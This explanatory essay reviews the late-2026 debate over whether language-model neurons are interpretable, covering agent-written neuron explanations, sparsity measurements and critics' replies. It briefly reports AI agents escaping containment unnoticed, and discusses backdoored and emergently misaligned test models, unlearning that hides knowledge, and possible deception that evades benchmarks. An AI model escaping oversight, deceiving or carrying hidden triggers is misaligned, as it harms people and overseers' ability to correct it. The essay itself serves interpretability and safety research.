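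### Writing text to activate a neuron

Cammarata also needed a way to check explanations without relying on whether people found them convincing. In the test DeepTech describes, one AI agent studies a neuron and writes an explanation. A second agent, which has no access to the neuron's weights or activations, uses the explanation to write new text that should make the neuron fire.

The researchers tried this with 200 randomly chosen neurons and also asked for counterexamples, texts close in meaning that should not activate the neuron. Among the explanations they could evaluate, 76% of the new texts meant to activate a neuron did so strongly, and 11% of the counterexamples activated it by mistake. The counterexamples make this a good test. If a neuron responded only to sports cars, the explanation "cars" might get a reasonable number of hits, but it would probably also produce more false alarms.

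The test is much less sensitive to what an explanation leaves out. Someone who believes that the previous section's neuron, which fires equally for "cat" and "car", detects only cars can write a hundred sentences about cars and score 100%. The 2023 method would have penalised that explanation. So the 76% is good evidence that most of the explanations were at least partly right, but weak evidence that each neuron responds to only one thing. DeepTech similarly notes that accurate predictions on many new samples don't guarantee that an explanation covers everything a neuron does.

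The agents also examined up to 100,000 attribution graphs, which show how much earlier neurons contributed to later ones on particular inputs. Cammarata expects this work to build on itself, because an explained neuron gives clues about the neurons connected to it.

### "Neurons as an Interpretable Basis"

The companion paper followed on 10 November, with Cammarata as its last author. Tigges and colleagues set out three ways neurons could have been hopeless to interpret. Neurons might rarely have identifiable roles of their own, fire strongly on inputs too varied for any short description, or be impossible to describe precisely enough to predict their activity. Earlier work had already given some reason to expect otherwise. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Arora and colleagues that built subject–verb agreement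 circuits from ordinary neurons. Those circuits were about as sparse and as faithful to the model as circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features.

The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router selects a few for each token. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero and found that the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. A 2.9% rise from 2 to 2.058, for example, would lower the typical probability given to the correct token from about 13.5% to 12.8%.

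The weak activations change from token to token, so this does not mean that the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons. inneratom-ai (2026) explains in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the rule keeps the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts. The rule does not apply to a shared expert that runs on every token. Counting that expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons.

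An average can also hide damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues devote a section to restoring reasoning with "double-negative activations", presumably those in which *g* and *u* are both negative. These tend to be small, like the 0.3 in the earlier example, so a rule that keeps only strong activations would usually discard them. The need to restore them suggests that reasoning suffered more than the 2.9% average.

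Tigges and colleagues study what a neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and how later neurons use its output. They then group its activations into modes, each with its own computational function. Two texts on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron serves the same function in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. An appendix describes a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for "Tornado". The two words share an ending, much as the words behind CLIP's Philadelphia neuron share their first letters.

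Agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used it in two tests. In the detection test, the judge predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text. Random text is an easy comparison, since even a vague description such as "places in the American West" would usually distinguish passages about Colorado from other passages. The counterexamples in the 200-neuron test were harder.

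The simulation test was more demanding and resembled the direct test that was too expensive to run widely in 2023. The researchers removed a neuron, measured the damage, and then replaced the neuron's activations with ones predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. If removing a neuron does 10 units of damage and at most 8 can be undone, 73% means about 5.8 units, or 58% of the total. The 73% figure applies only where the neuron fires strongly.

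The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the agents had found something the neurons respond to, but it doesn't rule out the neurons having other functions.

Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic" and find that their descriptions of neurons become less precise as activations get weaker. The paper's case for legibility is strongest above the 97th percentile of a neuron's activations and below the 3rd, where neurons have most of their effect. The essay's claim also covers dense language models and models with trillions of parameters, but the sparsity figures come from this one mixture-of-experts model.

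## October to December 2026: replies, tests and what follows for safety

Cammarata's essay reached far more people than interpretability research usually does, largely because of what it might mean for controlling AI. Over the summer, AI agents from leading companies had escaped containment and caused disruption on the public internet, often without the companies noticing. MIT Technology Review interviewed Cammarata the day after the essay began to attract wide attention. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, a summary of the magazine's report, he believes his message offers some hope to a pessimistic AI safety community.

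For legible neurons to make AI safer, four things have to be true:

1. Researchers can understand most of a model's neurons.
2. They can combine those neurons into circuits that show how the model computes its outputs.
3. The circuits explain behaviour that matters for safety, such as deception.
4. AI agents can do this work fast enough to keep up with new models.

Most of Cammarata's evidence concerns individual neurons. The attribution graphs are a start on circuits, and the 200-neuron test shows that agents can do some of the work, but neither explains why a model would deceive someone. In the interview, he said that some people had taken his claims too far, that the news was limited and not a full solution, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

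In CLIP, jealousy was roughly the success neuron plus the grumpiness neuron, so someone with perfect descriptions of both could still fail to notice that the model represents jealousy. If a model represents an intention to deceive as a similar pattern across many neurons with ordinary functions, describing them one at a time won't reveal it.

### From a hunch to outside tests

Chris Potts of Stanford said that the essay amounted to little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Another researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, and a third called it the most important AI paper of the year. Potts's criticism had some merit in October, when the figures for language models were still preliminary. The companion paper then supported the essay with measurements, although for only one model.

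On the forum LessWrong, J Bostock made a practical argument in the essay's favour. Researchers who trace circuits often begin by training transcoders, which are second models that imitate MLP blocks using parts that are easier to read. Bostock pointed out that researchers could now skip this step and trace circuits in the raw network. He was replying to a more guarded summary of the essay in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026). Africa called the most optimistic version, in which legible neurons are most of what interpretability needs, "highly speculative".

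The best outside support comes from Shone and Dunlap's study of neurons' outputs, done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. A neuron's output can be much simpler than the inputs that make it fire. A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A neuron with activation *a* adds *a* × *w* to the stream, where *w* is a list of numbers fixed in training. Many kinds of text may make *a* large, but the neuron can only add a positive or negative multiple of *w*.

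For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, activates on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. Both times it pushes the model towards the word "John", although it looks polysemantic when judged by what activates it. An automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention John.

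Looking at outputs is also a good way to test for superposition. Suppose a neuron stores "cat" and "car" together only to save space. It has one *w* for both, so whenever it fires for a cat it also adds something about cars, and other neurons have to cancel that. The 1% figure from Shone and Dunlap means such double contributions are rare. That is hard to explain if neurons often store unrelated concepts together, unless the J-lens, the tool they used to interpret outputs, often misses the weaker of two concepts.

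The result doesn't show how well anyone can predict when a neuron will fire, which is much of what a safety auditor wants to know. An auditor who finds a neuron that makes a model more likely to deny something still has to work out what makes the neuron fire.

The companion paper's results may also be partly due to the kind of model it studied. inneratom-ai found that expert neurons in mixture-of-experts models look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. If a router sent one expert nothing but legal text, that expert's neurons could not fire on anything else. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of using the router's groups. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from grouping the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet run this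 check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used. In that model, the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, so the finding may not apply to it.

### Clean neurons, crowded connections

Jacob Hilton, of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, put the share of a leading model's internals that researchers understand at under 0.01%. He also wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Cammarata writes that "we can now understand most neurons" in models with up to trillions of parameters.

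Both could be right, because knowing what a neuron responds to is a small part of knowing how a model works. It doesn't explain how hundreds of thousands of neurons together produce a working computer program. Small errors also add up. If an explanation depends on 100 neurons, and each description independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%. The press summary gave no calculation for Hilton's figure, so I would read it as "almost nothing" rather than as a measurement.

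To find out how many neurons an explanation would have to cover, inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Of these, 17 were dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole of each MLP block. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token so that its loss rose by no more than 2.9%, the figure from the companion paper.

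In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose in the other dense families too:

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Increase in model size | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed |
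| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270M, 27B | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 14B | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B, 7B | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B, 8B | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The falling share fits Cammarata's picture of networks that become more specialised as they grow. The rising number makes it harder to explain everything a large model does on a given token. The increase may be somewhat exaggerated, because larger models usually have a lower loss, and 2.9% of a lower loss is a stricter limit. An explanation of one behaviour can also be far smaller. The subject–verb agreement circuits mentioned earlier needed only about 100 neurons.

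Despite its title, *LLMs are not already clean* does not test whether each neuron has one job. A model could need 286,000 neurons per token even if every neuron had a clear description. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to check the 90% figure.

A harder problem for circuits may be the connections. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models do compress features in something like the way superposition describes, but in the residual stream and not in the neurons. She gives four reasons:

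- Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.
- The residual stream has a much greater need for compression.
- Correcting the errors that come from superposition in the neurons is probably not worth the cost.
- VPD, a Goodfire method that breaks a model's weights into components, found fewer working components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons.

In a model with 30 layers of 16,000 neurons and a residual stream of 4,000 numbers, 480,000 neurons write to the same 4,000 numbers. The model needs compression because the neurons can't each have a direction to themselves.

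Linsefors bases her expectation partly on toy models, and it applies to well-trained networks that are close to full capacity. If she is right, Cammarata is right about neurons, but part of the old difficulty now lies in the connections between them.

The earlier example with features A, B and C shows how this could happen. Suppose three early neurons each detect a different feature and write its arrow to a residual stream of two numbers, and three later neurons each respond to a different one of those features. Each of the six neurons then handles only one feature. The strength of the connection from an early neuron to a later one is how far the early neuron's arrow lies along the later neuron's. It is 1 when the features match and −0.5 when they don't. Six of the nine connections therefore exist only because three arrows can't all be at right angles in two dimensions, but someone reading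 the weights might wrongly conclude that A is there to suppress B.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call these accidental connections interference weights. They point out that the connections would remain a problem even if researchers had a perfect set of features. They trained a one-layer model to study these connections and scored each one by how much it affects the model's outputs and whether the effect helps. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens, because the two features they joined were never active together.

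That suggests fixing the problem by ignoring connections between things that never fire together. Attribution graphs do something similar by counting only what contributes on a particular input. Ignoring such connections could be a safety problem because a connection that looks unused may be an accident, or it may serve a very rare situation. A hidden behaviour with an unusual trigger would rely on the second kind, so a researcher who discarded every connection that looked unused could miss it.

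*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire's work, says that researchers wanted interpretability partly to anticipate problems before anyone ran into them. An explanation that holds only for inputs researchers have already tried is much less useful for that.

Shone and Dunlap give two reasons to be more hopeful about circuits. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so researchers can compare neurons from different layers without a separate dictionary for each layer. When they studied how models recall facts, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the knowledge was still readable. Facts are a fairly easy case, though, because researchers already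 know the right answer and which concepts ought to be involved.

### Nanda's doubt and the pragmatic alternative

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the essay was interesting but didn't significantly change the big picture of interpretability. That fits his team's 2025 move away from full reverse-engineering. The team now measures its progress on proxy tasks, test problems that stand in for the real ones.

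A team can follow this strategy even if it believes that most neurons make sense, because it may still think that a simple classifier, or a change to the training data, will solve a given problem sooner. Evidence that neurons are clean should make reverse-engineering look more feasible. That evidence alone won't persuade someone like Nanda that reverse-engineering is the best use of researchers' time, but better results on practical tasks might.

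In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried neurons on several such tasks, using open-weight models. They chose each neuron by what makes it fire and what it contributes, and sometimes had an AI agent make the choice. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons' output vectors worked about as well as steering it with trained methods.

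On detection, this mostly supports the pragmatists, since the trained classifier usually performs better. But training a classifier requires labelled examples, which don't exist for kinds of deception that nobody has caught. A neuron that already responds to what we want to detect needs no extra training, so it could be most useful where a classifier can't be trained.

The auditing results are closer to what safety researchers want from circuits. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave with the same neuron in the original model. Some had backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours and showed that the extra training had reused functions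 the neurons already had.

They also examined "unlearning", which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A model that has lost the knowledge can get the same test score as one that still has it but fails to use it. Examining the neurons helped show which had happened, and how. This is probably the best example so far of neuron-level work finding something that matters for safety that an ordinary test could miss.

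The audit is still some way from explaining deception in a leading model. Researchers had planted the hidden behaviours, and the auditor could compare the model before and after they did so. Deception that developed during months of ordinary training would be harder to isolate, because that training also changes a great deal else. Potts complained that the underlying problems are no easier. That now looks too strong, at least for audits like these, but nobody in this exchange has shown that the problems are easy.

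### Whether agents can do the work in time

Cammarata wants researchers to run experiments "at agentic scale", with many AI agents proposing and testing explanations. His hope of understanding whole networks depends heavily on this approach, because no human team could inspect every neuron in a model with trillions of parameters.

Agents can already do some alignment research quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems, one at a time. The problems included deception, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and tried again to improve its scores on safety benchmarks. The best methods also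 worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

This supports Cammarata's confidence in agents more than his case for reverse-engineering. The agents reduced deception by retraining the model, without first working out which neurons were responsible. If that keeps working, a developer short of time may not wait for an explanation. But a better score could mean either that the model has become more honest or that it has learned to deceive in ways the benchmark doesn't catch. The unlearning results are a reason to take the second possibility seriously, and researchers might need to study the model's circuits to tell the two apart.

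The agents also had a benchmark that showed whether each attempt had worked. Agents that describe single neurons can be tested in a similar way, by checking whether a description predicts when the neuron fires. There is no equally simple score for an explanation of why a model deceived someone. Chen and colleagues cite an argument that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks of this kind, because people's judgement is flawed and they miss the agents' mistakes. Thousands of agents could produce plausible circuit explanations much faster than anyone could check them.

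They would also need access to the right models. testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether Goodfire's techniques apply to models whose designs are secret, though they think at least some of the work should transfer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. A deal might let Goodfire test its methods on OpenAI's strongest models. It would also give Goodfire a financial reason to favour the optimistic reading, so tests by people outside both companies would be more credible.
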